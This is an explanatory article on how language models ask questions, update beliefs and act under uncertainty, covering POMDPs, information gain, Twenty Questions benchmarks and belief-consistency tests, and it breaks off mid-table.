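# Language models as sequential decision-makers: asking questions, updating beliefs and acting under uncertainty

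## What a sequential decision is and how a good one is recognised

Sequential decision-making means choosing actions one after another, where each action can bring new information that later choices can use. A doctor does this when taking a patient's history before ordering a scan, and so does a player of Twenty Questions, who has twenty yes/no questions to work out what the other player is thinking of. Statisticians and operations researchers have studied such problems since the middle of the twentieth century. The problems now matter for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people have begun to give them jobs that start from incomplete information, such as drawing up a delivery schedule or interviewing a patient.

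An agent here is the language model under test together with the program that passes it observations and carries out its actions. The hidden state is the set of facts that determine the right answer but that the agent cannot observe, such as the object in Twenty Questions or the disease in a medical consultation. The agent begins with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. It chooses an action, receives an observation, updates the belief and chooses again, until it commits to an answer or runs out of turns.

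### The formal model

The standard model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six components. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent gets clues about the state but never observes it directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence.

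| Component | Meaning | In Twenty Questions | In a medical consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world could be | Every object the other player might have in mind | Every condition the patient might have |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Ask a question, name the object | Question the patient, order a test, give a diagnosis |
| Transition function | How probable each next state is after an action | The object stays the same | The condition rarely changes during the visit |
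| Reward | What an action earns or costs in a given state | A win for the right name, a turn lost for each question | A correct diagnosis, less the cost of tests |
| Observations | What the agent can receive | "Yes" or "no" | Answers and test results |
| Observation function | How probable each observation is, given the action and the resulting state | Certain, if the answerer makes no mistakes | How often a test is positive in people with the disease |

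The answerer is whoever or whatever knows the hidden state and replies to the questions: a person, a program or a second language model.

Bayes' rule governs the update. If the action leaves the hidden state alone, as a question does, the new belief b′ in a state s after an observation o is

b′(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) / P(o)

The agent raises or lowers the probability of each possibility according to how likely that possibility made the latest observation. If the agent's action may have changed the situation, it first works out the possible results and then applies this rule. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the only one that looks different. The robot is equally likely to be in the first, second or fourth. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal.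 Its belief is now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. Not seeing the goal is evidence that the robot didn't start in the second cell, since from there it would probably have reached the goal.

A correctly computed belief contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, so an agent that has it doesn't need to keep a record of earlier steps. A POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions such as asking questions. Asking takes time, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns something about the map. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore have the agent weigh an action's reward, its effects on the world and the information it provides in a single calculation.

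### Counting information: eight animals

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a belief contains, in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

For N equally likely possibilities this comes to log₂ N, the number of times one would have to halve the list to get down to a single item. Information gain is the fall in entropy once an answer has come in. Before asking, the agent can only compute the expected information gain (EIG) of a question q, which averages that fall over the possible answers:

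EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(o | q) × H(b after o)

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this quantity to choose experiments as well as questions, following a 1956 proposal by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

Suppose the hidden animal is equally likely to be a penguin, duck, owl, ostrich, dolphin, otter, horse or cat. The belief then has 3 bits of entropy. "Is it a bird?" leaves four animals whether the answer is yes or no, so 2 bits remain and the question yields exactly 1 bit. "Is it the penguin?" has a one in eight chance of a yes, which would remove all 3 bits. If the answer is no, seven animals remain and the entropy drops only to 2.81 bits, a reduction of 0.19. On average, the question yields 3/8 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits.

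An agent that halves the list each time always finishes in 3 questions. One that names the animals in turn needs between 1 and 7, because a seventh "no" leaves only the eighth animal. Its average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375. The difference is modest with eight animals but grows quickly as the list gets longer. Twenty perfect halvings can identify one object among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, while twenty guesses at single objects can check only twenty of them.

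The even split is best because a yes/no question yields the most information on average when the agent thinks both answers are equally likely. It yields less if the answerer is sometimes wrong. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Battleship, a game in which a player hunts for ships on a hidden grid. Whether a question splits the possibilities evenly depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent had good reason to give the penguin a probability of one half, "Is it the penguin?" would be worth a full bit. An agent that updates its beliefs badly will therefore also ask bad questions, even if it picks the best question according to its own beliefs.

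### When a bit is worth nothing

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, even though a decision may depend on very little of it. Suppose a zookeeper must prepare an enclosure for one of the same eight animals before its crate arrives. Building a pool costs 2 units. Leaving it out costs nothing for a land animal and 10 units for one that needs water, as the penguin, duck, dolphin and otter do. With no further information, the keeper should build the pool, because going without would cost 5 units on average.

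"Is it a bird?" still carries a full bit. But two of the four birds need water and so do two of the four mammals, so after either answer the odds are what they were and the keeper builds the pool anyway. "Does it need water?" carries one bit too, and it lets the keeper skip the pool half the time, which brings the expected cost down from 2 to 1. The value of information (VOI) captures the difference. Writing U for how good an outcome is, and letting a range over the available actions,

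VOI(q) = Σ P(o | q) × max over a of E[U | a, o] − max over a of E[U | a]

This is how much better the agent expects to do by hearing the answer before deciding. It is 0 for the bird question and 1 for the water question, so the keeper should give up nothing for an answer to the first and up to 1 unit for an answer to the second.

A fact can look important even when learning it would not improve the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy-blending task in which the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so a planner who never asks about the price loses nothing.

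Regret measures the shortfall after the fact. With U* for what the best available choice would have achieved at a step and U for what the agent achieved,

regret = Σ (U* − U), summed over the steps

A keeper who built no pool and then receives an otter has a regret of 8, the 10 units lost minus the 2 that a pool would have cost. A keeper who built the pool and receives a horse has a regret of 2, even though building it was the right choice on the evidence. A single regret figure therefore reflects both judgement and luck, and only an average over many cases can separate them. Tang and colleagues use a worst-case version of regret, which needs no probabilities. For each unknown fact, they compute the most that the safest plan could still lose. A fact scores zero if the same plan is optimal whether or not the fact holds.

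### Putting a language model into the loop

A language model turns text into text and keeps nothing from one call to the next unless something hands it back. That is the job of the harness (also "scaffold"), the program around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use. On each turn the harness assembles a prompt from the task and the record so far, the model writes an action, and the harness carries the action out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats this as a POMDP whose observations and actions are text, with model and scaffold jointly determining what the agent does. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, write the record for a simulated consultation as

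h = (x₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)

where x₀ is a one-sentence referral and each action a is followed by its observation o.

This record is a transcript. It contains the information needed to compute the agent's beliefs, but the model has to work out the probabilities afresh from the text on every turn. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended intermediate reasoning before answering, and they can use it to list the remaining candidates or do the arithmetic of an update. A harness can also do some of this work. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested models on repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, showing them either the raw list of past rounds or a count and average for each option. GPT-4, a 2023 model, explored adequately in only one set-up, which combined the summary with a hint to explore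 and step-by-step reasoning. The result is old, but a summary of this kind still does part of the work of a belief update for the model.

A test score therefore reflects both a model and its harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes. How much the harness contributes is in dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three harnesses and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. If about half of all runs succeed, these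 percentages correspond to a typical spread of under 3 percentage points between harnesses and about 8 between models. One of the three models, however, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse under one particular harness. The evidence on both sides comes from programming, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is for question-asking, but comparisons between models are safer when all of them ran in the same harness.

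### Why a complete prompt tests something else

Most familiar tests of language models put every relevant fact into the prompt and check the answer, so they do not assess how well a model chooses what to find out. Ravenda and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,000 published medical cases twice, once as a complete record and once as an interview with a simulated patient, in which the model had to ask its own questions and order its own tests. Every model was less accurate in the interview, by between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was best with the complete record, at 83.9%, and third in the interview, at 47.4%.

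Planning shows the same gap. When Tang and colleagues told four models all the facts, their first plan could not be carried out on 5–28% of tasks. When the models had to get the missing facts from a simulated operator, this rose to 58–98%. Both studies used mostly smaller and cheaper models, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest systems of late 2026. Giving a model all the facts is still useful as a control, because a model that fails even then may be unable to solve the task, whereas one that fails only when facts are missing has trouble getting them.

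### What to compare an agent with

Final success alone does not show which choices in a sequence were good. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) criticises earlier multi-turn tests for scoring final success without specifying which information the model should have requested or checking whether it stopped only once it had enough. A model can also get better information without making much better decisions. In Battleship, Grand and colleagues had a program pick the most informative of several questions that a model proposed. This improved the questions of two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, a good deal, but their targeting score rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

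Whichever part is tested, a score such as 0.4 bits per question means little without a comparison. Studies in this field often compare models with an ideal agent, human players, or simple baselines such as random choice.

An ideal agent is a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses well. Filbry and colleagues run it in two ways. In the first, it receives the evidence that the language model collected and computes what the model should believe, which isolates the model's updating errors. In the second, it also picks its own experiments, which shows how much all of the model's mistakes hurt its performance. The model can beat the ideal agent on a single run, because an agent that jumps to a conclusion after one observation is sometimes right, but over many runs jumping to conclusions loses more than it gains. The ideal agent needs a known set of possibilities with known probabilities,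 which are not available for a real patient or customer. Planning a whole sequence perfectly also takes so much computation that the program often looks only one step ahead.

Human performance is a less demanding standard but in some ways a more informative one, because people face the same open-ended problem without a probability table. Grand and colleagues recorded 126 Battleship games by 42 participants recruited online. These players did not ask the most informative questions available, but their questions were useful and rarely wasted. Their results show how ordinary players perform, which is a lower standard than expert play and should not be mistaken for it.

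Simple baselines set a minimum standard for a player's decisions. A random player ignores everything it has learned, and a greedy one always takes whatever looks best at the moment and never explores. In the Battleship study, Llama-4-Scout, playing unaided, beat random firing in 68.8% of matched games, which is a weak result because random firing makes no use of earlier hits and misses.

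## Choosing the next question: Twenty Questions and similar guessing games

Twenty Questions mainly tests how well a player chooses the next question. The player needs only everyday knowledge, and guessing an object uses up one of the twenty turns, like any other question. The player also has to compose each question, as in a conversation, instead of picking from a menu. The game ends in a clear win or loss, and researchers who know the list of possible objects can calculate how many bits of information each question yielded.

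Psychologists were using the game to study question-asking by the 1960s. Mosher and Hornsby (1966) contrasted questions that cut off a whole category, such as "Is it a bird?", with questions that test one possibility, such as "Is it the penguin?". According to the summary in *Re-Search* (2026), children start with single guesses and move on to questions that narrow the field. That paper uses a similar game to test whether language models can find a research idea through yes/no questions. Guessing a single candidate is a mistake only while many remain. When two equally likely animals are left, "Is it the duck?" gives a full bit of information and wins the game half the time.

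### The first tests on language models

Substantial research on language models playing these games began in 2023. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, play with known sets of candidates and computed the expected information gain of its questions. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly built entity-deduction games, in which a model has to identify a hidden thing or person, and used reinforcement learning to train better questioners. LMRL-Gym, a collection of multi-turn tasks for training models, included Twenty Questions and a variant called Guess My City.

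These models are long out of date, and the tests were limited. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, point out that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only one model and that LMRL-Gym recorded success without measuring what each question contributed. Neither study compared models with and without extended reasoning. Pedrozo and colleagues designed their experiment to make that comparison and to measure each question's contribution.

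### Forty cities, with the list shown or hidden

Pedrozo and colleagues used Guess My City with the world's 40 most populous cities. Each city was the target three times, for a total of 120 games per model, and each game had a limit of 30 turns. In every game, one language model asked the questions, a second answered them, and a third, the "pruner", removed the cities that each answer ruled out. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered and pruned in all games.

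A game with 40 possible cities starts with log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, of uncertainty. The researchers computed each turn's information gain from the number of cities left before and after pruning. If 24 of the 40 cities were in Asia, a "yes" to "Is it in Asia?" would yield log₂(40/24), or 0.74 bits, and a "no" would yield log₂(40/16), or 1.32 bits. An agent that halved the list every time and then named the city would need about six turns.

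Every model played under two conditions. On each turn it saw either the transcript alone or the transcript with a list of the cities not yet ruled out. The turn counts below include lost games.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Win rate, list shown | Turns | Win rate, list hidden | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | No | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.10 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 1.00 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 14.9 |
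| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.77 | 16.0 | 0.08 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 1.00 | 8.9 | 0.94 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 1.00 | 9.3 | 0.81 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on word games | No | 0.78 with list hidden, 1.00 shown | 9.6 shown | 0.78 | 17.2 |

Hiding the list made the game harder for every model and roughly doubled the number of turns even for the best of them. Qwen3-30B's win rate without reasoning fell from 100% to 10%, while the reasoning version still won 93% of its games. Those two versions were trained separately, so Qwen3-8B gives a cleaner comparison, because the same model was tested with its reasoning mode on and off. With the list hidden, it won 8% of its games without reasoning and 94% with it. But Llama-3.1-8B, an older model with no reasoning mode, won 81% of the time, so a model can play this game fairly well without extended reasoning.

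Poor questions only partly explain the losses. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B without reasoning gained on average 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the city, which leaves the equivalent of 1.3 cities on the pruner's list, yet it lost 92% of its games. It may have failed to name the city partly because it never saw the list and so didn't know that there were only 40 possibilities. The prompt also told the questioner to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, which a model could read as a ban on naming a city, although Qwen3-30B won every game under the same instruction when it could see the list.

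Unfinished games also distort the average information gain. A game can yield at most 5.32 bits in total, so one that runs for 30 turns cannot average more than 0.18 bits per turn, however good its early questions were. Qwen3-30B without reasoning averaged 0.70 bits per turn with the list and 0.14 without it.

### The questions a model considered and the one it asked

Reasoning traces can show which other questions a model considered. Pedrozo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every question that the two reasoning models had considered before asking one, then computed how many bits of information each would have gained.

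When the list was hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and asked the best one 19% of the time. Its questions gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones it considered would have gained 0.94. Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 questions per turn and asked the best one 25% of the time. Its questions gained 0.43 bits on average, while the best ones it considered would have gained 0.88. When the list was shown, Qwen3-8B asked its best question more often than Qwen3-30B did (36% of the time compared with 26%), but Qwen3-30B considered better questions and gained more from each one it asked (0.77 bits compared with 0.66).

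The models' apparent loss of about half the available information overstates how badly they chose their questions. With the list shown, Qwen3-30B's best candidate questions would have gained 1.40 bits on average, but the expected gain from a yes/no question is at most 1 bit. The researchers evidently ranked the questions by what they would have gained given the true city. On that measure, "Is it in Japan?" beats an even split whenever the city is Tokyo, so even an ideal agent would often fail to pick the "best" question. Ranking the same candidates by expected information gain would show how much of the loss came from poor choices rather than bad luck.

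### Questions that allow more than yes or no

Real conversations are rarely limited to yes-or-no questions. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer et al., 2025) lets the questioner ask any question except "What is the object?" The target is one of 858 everyday objects, and the questioner gets no list of candidates and at most 50 questions. An open question can yield far more than one bit. If an object is equally likely to be made of any of eight materials, including metal, "What is it made of?" yields 3 bits about the material, while "Is it metal?" yields 0.54.

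When Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study, was allowed to ask open questions, only 5.9% of its questions were open. It found 39.4% of the objects, against 32.1% when the rules allowed only yes/no questions. When the researchers required open questions, with an exception for direct guesses, its success rate rose to 97.4%. The same rule raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%. Much of this gain comes from the answerer giving more information in each reply, so these scores are not comparable with those from ordinary Twenty Questions. They do show that the models could ask useful open questions but did not do so by default.

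Without a list of candidates, there is nothing to count down from, so Hutson and colleagues devised two substitutes for information gain:

- The concept measure uses a separate language model to read each question and answer and list the concepts they support or contradict, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", each with a score r between −1 and 1. The program multiplies a concept's weight by e^r and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ b′(c) log(b′(c)/b(c)), which measures how far the new weights b′ have moved from the old weights b.
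- The knowledge-graph measure uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a knife is sharp". It keeps the objects that match at least one property implied by the answer. The information gain is log₂ of the number of objects before the answer divided by the number after it.

Games with more informative questions were shorter. Expected game length was 43% lower when the concept measure was one standard deviation higher, which would shorten a 20-question game to about 11 questions. It was 19% lower for the same increase in the knowledge-graph measure, which would shorten a 20-question game to about 16.

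This is a correlation, and part of it may result from how the concept measure is calculated. The program gives each new concept an earlier weight of one in a trillion, so any answer that introduces one scores very highly. Long games run out of new concepts, which lowers their average score however good the questions are. Easy objects may also produce both informative answers and short games.

People did much better than the models did by default, though only four people played, too few to set a human standard. Two of the researchers found 96.3% of their objects, and two volunteers new to the task found 88.8%. The volunteers took about 9 questions per successful game, compared with 23 for Llama-3.3-70B.

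### Results for newer models

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* covers Twenty Questions as well as mathematics, logic, biology and medicine. Its Twenty Questions games have the usual limit of 20 turns, and the guesser does not see the list of candidates. The targets are 111 common animals, places, foods and objects, plus a second set of 200 things. The answerer may decline to give a clear yes or no when a question is ambiguous. Each model played against two different answerers.

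| Questioner | Common targets, GPT-5-mini answering | Common targets, Qwen3-30B answering | Things, GPT-5-mini answering | Things, Qwen3-30B answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 45.9% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.9% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Even GPT-5 failed to find almost half of the common targets. Each of its questions was expected to remove about 20% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% for the small open model gpt-oss-20B, which found only 17.1% of the same targets. Some of that difference in success comes from how well a model updates its beliefs after each answer. For most models, uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because they established the broad category and then struggled to ask questions that separated similar candidates.

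*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tests the most recent models in a stricter game. The questioner saw N opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, with N between 4 and 1,024, and had exactly log₂ N questions to find the target paragraph. With 1,024 paragraphs, it had ten questions, so each had to split the remaining candidates evenly. The questioner could see all the paragraphs throughout but had to work out which ones were still possible. The same model played both roles, and the answerer saw only the target paragraph.

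Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 won between 45 and 56 of their 68 games. Claude Opus 5 won 28. A simple formula fits the pooled results of the leading five:

probability of winning = 0.928^(log₂ N)

This gives 86% for 4 paragraphs and 47% for 1,024. The models lost more often on larger sets because more rounds had to go right, while the risk of a mistake in each round stayed about the same. This game has no spare turns, whereas in ordinary Twenty Questions a player can often recover from a wasted one.

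Potash found little relation between success and the amount of reasoning, which varied by a factor of 4.5 between models. This is compatible with the results for the 40 cities. Turning reasoning on helped the Qwen models greatly, but among models that reason, longer reasoning did not reliably produce better play.

In a harder variant, the player must work out what an object can be used for. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), the questioner sees eight possible uses and may ask only about physical properties such as shape and material. The best of 15 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 45.9% of games, about 20 percentage points below the human players. A program that always chose the question that reduced entropy most reached only 51.2%. A player therefore needs to choose good questions and also know which combinations of properties make a use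 possible. Gaps in that knowledge probably explain some of the models' shortfall.

### Repetition, guessing and losing track

Repetition is the best-documented fault. Hutson and colleagues describe models asking runs of near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany. Information gain dropped sharply when a model asked several questions of the same type in a row. When the researchers banned consecutive questions of the same type, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. This is better evidence than the correlation with game length because the researchers changed the questioning and observed the result.

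Direct guesses accounted for 21.7% of that model's questions. Games lasted about 40 questions on average, including failed games, so the model made eight or nine guesses per game. Most of them came late, after questions about properties and functions. Guessing at the outset was less of a problem than continuing to guess when earlier questions had not narrowed the possibilities enough.

The newest models have a milder version of the same weakness. The opening questions in Potash's game should get a "yes" about half the time, but the rates for the six models were 49, 49, 44, 41, 34 and 22%. A question with a 22% chance of a "yes" gives 0.76 bits of information on average, instead of 1. The imbalance was as large with 8 paragraphs as with 1,024, so the length of the text does not explain it, and some models seem to tend to ask narrow questions regardless.

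Only two models gained a full bit of information per question, and only those two sometimes split the list by title, for instance by asking whether the title starts with a letter from A to M. Such questions are efficient when a program answers them, but a person may find them odd or hard to answer. For that reason, *Game of Thought* (2026), which studies worst-case play, told its models to avoid them.

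How often a model loses track of which candidates remain depends on the model and on the information in view. In one game from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the small model Qwen3-4B had good evidence that the target was a kind of bear, yet it returned to candidates that the answers had excluded and guessed wrong. The models in Potash's game had all the paragraphs in view, and only 2–4% of their losses came from naming a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. They lost far more often because their questions had not separated the target from another candidate or because the answerer had made a mistake.

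### When the answerer is wrong

A wrong answer in a guessing game removes the true target from consideration and is hard to detect. In Potash's game, between 90.0% and 99.4% of answers agreed with the judges' verdict, depending on the model. If errors are independent, the chance that a ten-question game contains no wrong answers is 35% at the low end of that range and 94% at the high end.

Wrong answers caused 82% of Claude Opus 5's failures. Of the 34 errors that all the judges agreed on, 32 were "no" answers about something stated in the paragraph's first sentence. The model's poor score is therefore a poor measure of how well it asks questions. Among the five leading models, weak questions caused 63% of failures.

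Instructions to the answerer can also cause errors. In a pilot, Potash told the answerer to use only the document, and just 21% of its answers were "yes" when about half should have been. For example, a paragraph about a Spanish media group does not mention that Spain is in Europe, so "no" was a literal but correct answer to a question about Europe. The final version allowed the answerer to use ordinary world knowledge.

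Borderline questions are a different problem, because competent answerers disagree about them. Asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, Qwen3-30B answered "no", while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and a human annotator declined to give a clear answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* audited 1,669 turns and found that GPT-5-mini answered only 0.1% of them wrongly, although the questioner failed in 72% of the audited games. Wrong answers to clear questions cannot account for that many failures. But the audit left out borderline cases, since it covered only turns on which two stronger models agreed on a definite yes or no. Those cases may affect how questioners compare. When Qwen3-30B replaced GPT-5-mini as the answerer, GPT-5's success on common targets fell from 54.1% to 39.6% and Gemini 3 Flash moved into first place.

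Giving the answerer facts about each object appears to make it more dependable. Jiang and colleagues gave their answerer a list of each object's physical properties, and its answers matched human labels on 93.4% of 300 questions. Most of the errors were in comparisons of size. When they replaced this answerer with GPT-5, success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points and the ranking of the six models they retested stayed the same.

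All these tests choose the target in advance and write it into the answerer's prompt. When a person instead tells a chatbot to "think of an object", the model has no stored choice unless the object appears in the text that the harness passes back. Each reply only has to fit the earlier ones, and several objects may still fit when the game ends. The model may arrive at the same object every time it rereads the transcript, but nothing guarantees this. Reasoning mode lets it write the object down, which helps only if the harness keeps the reasoning from one turn to the next. Rerunning the last turn several times from the same transcript would expose the problem, since an answerer with a fixed object should reveal the same one each time. The problem goes away if the model writes the object into a hidden note at the start and the harness returns that note on every turn.

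## Updating beliefs as answers come in

A question helps only if the player draws the right conclusion from the answer. To study that step, researchers need to know what a model believes before and after each piece of evidence. They cannot observe a belief directly, and different methods of estimating it don't always give the same result.

### Reading out a belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. Researchers can also use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the question is multiple-choice, the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on show how the model divides its belief among the options. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) repeats each question with the options in different positions, so that a general preference for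 "A" cancels out.

Choices also reveal beliefs. A pool costs the zookeeper 2 and lacking a needed one costs 10, so building makes sense only if the chance of a water animal is above 20%. A zookeeper who builds therefore shows that they believe the chance is above 20%, but not the exact figure they have in mind. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both a model's stated beliefs and its actions, and counts a change in either as a shift in belief.

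Some researchers have a second "judge" model read the first model's reasoning and estimate its confidence. Others use a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a hidden fact from the network's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes in games where the opponent's cards, role or strategy were hidden. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. But the probe was trained on the correct answers, so it shows what information is available inside the model, which may be more than the model uses.

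### Tests of a rational belief

Researchers can check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing the right ones. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.35 should be willing to pay up to 0.35 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and whether it would not. The model answered 35% and 88%. At those prices, it would pay 1.23 for both tickets. Exactly one would pay out, so it would lose 0.23 whatever happened. Such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, exists whenever an agent's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

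A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. When researchers know the ideal agent's belief p, they can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as in *GuessingGame*, to measure how far the model's belief q is from it. The form used here is Σ p(s) × log₂(p(s) / q(s)), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the ideal agent still considers possible. Filbry and colleagues chose this form because ruling out a true hypothesis is usually a worse mistake in science than keeping a false one for too long. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence follows.

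A further test works even when nobody can compute the ideal belief. It relies on the fact that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next update. In the game with eight animals, the penguin starts at 1/8. "Is it a bird?" will move it to 1/4 or to 0 with equal chances, and the average of those is 1/8 again. An agent that expected its belief to rise should have raised it already. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn it into a regression over many questions:

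new belief − old belief = c + M × old belief + error

For a rational agent, M is zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If M is negative, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when an agent overreacts to each piece of evidence and then corrects itself.

Measurement error distorts this test. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.60 but readings of it vary between 0.55 and 0.65. After a reading of 0.65 the next will be lower on average, and after 0.55 it will be higher, so M comes out negative even though the belief never changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error makes even a perfectly rational agent look over-reactive, and derives a correction for it.

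### Consistency within one chat and across chats

Filbry and colleagues began with the betting test, because comparing a model's probabilities with Bayes' rule makes little sense if they do not form a coherent belief at all. They took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and built ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1.
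- A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke this rule by giving Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one chat, with the earlier answers in view, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in only one of 30. The test is strict because it counts any deviation, however small, and the models' answers vary somewhat between runs. Even so, a harness that collects probabilities in separate calls may get inconsistent ones, even if the model can keep them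 consistent within a single conversation.

### Twenty Questions and an invented protein laboratory

Filbry and colleagues then tested belief updating itself in two settings. The first was Twenty Questions with 40 target animals, where the model could ask any yes/no question and consider any animal. It kept a changing list of candidates and judged how well each one fitted all the answers so far. Because no one can specify the correct probabilities for such an open game, the researchers built the ideal agent from the model's own judgements of single answers. If a model gives an otter a 0.9 chance of producing one answer and a 0.8 chance of producing another, its score for the otter on both answers should reflect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The test measures whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, not whether they are factually correct.

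The second setting, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. A language model makes up names for proteins, attributes and experiments, and random numbers determine how they are related, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The prompt states all the probabilities. The agent has to identify which of eight proteins it has by choosing one of six experiments each turn.

A smaller example with four proteins shows the calculation. An experiment reveals that the protein's "Helix-Torsion Index" is −1.47. Each protein has its own bell curve for this index. The height of the curve at −1.47 is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. All four proteins were equally likely at the start, so

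P(Xylocorein) = 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase. It correctly ranked Xylocorein as more likely, but the probability was much too low, and its KL divergence from the ideal belief was 0.46 bits. With reasoning on, it wrote out the calculation and assigned Xylocorein 0.967.

This example is typical of the newer models. None of the five open models in the comparison updated accurately without reasoning. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did little better than guessing. With these errors, every model ended up assigning the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent that made its own choices, in both settings.

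Reasoning removed most of this gap. In the version of ProteinWorld with simple bell curves, all three reasoning models came close to the correct probabilities. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout, and in Twenty Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or answers cut short when the model used up its reasoning budget. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct results, which would add up in a long task with an update at every step.

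In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy, so no simple formula gives the answer. The usual solution is to simulate many random cases and count how often each protein produces the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without help. In one example with four proteins and two experimental results, it gave these probabilities:

| Protein | Ideal agent | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
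|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
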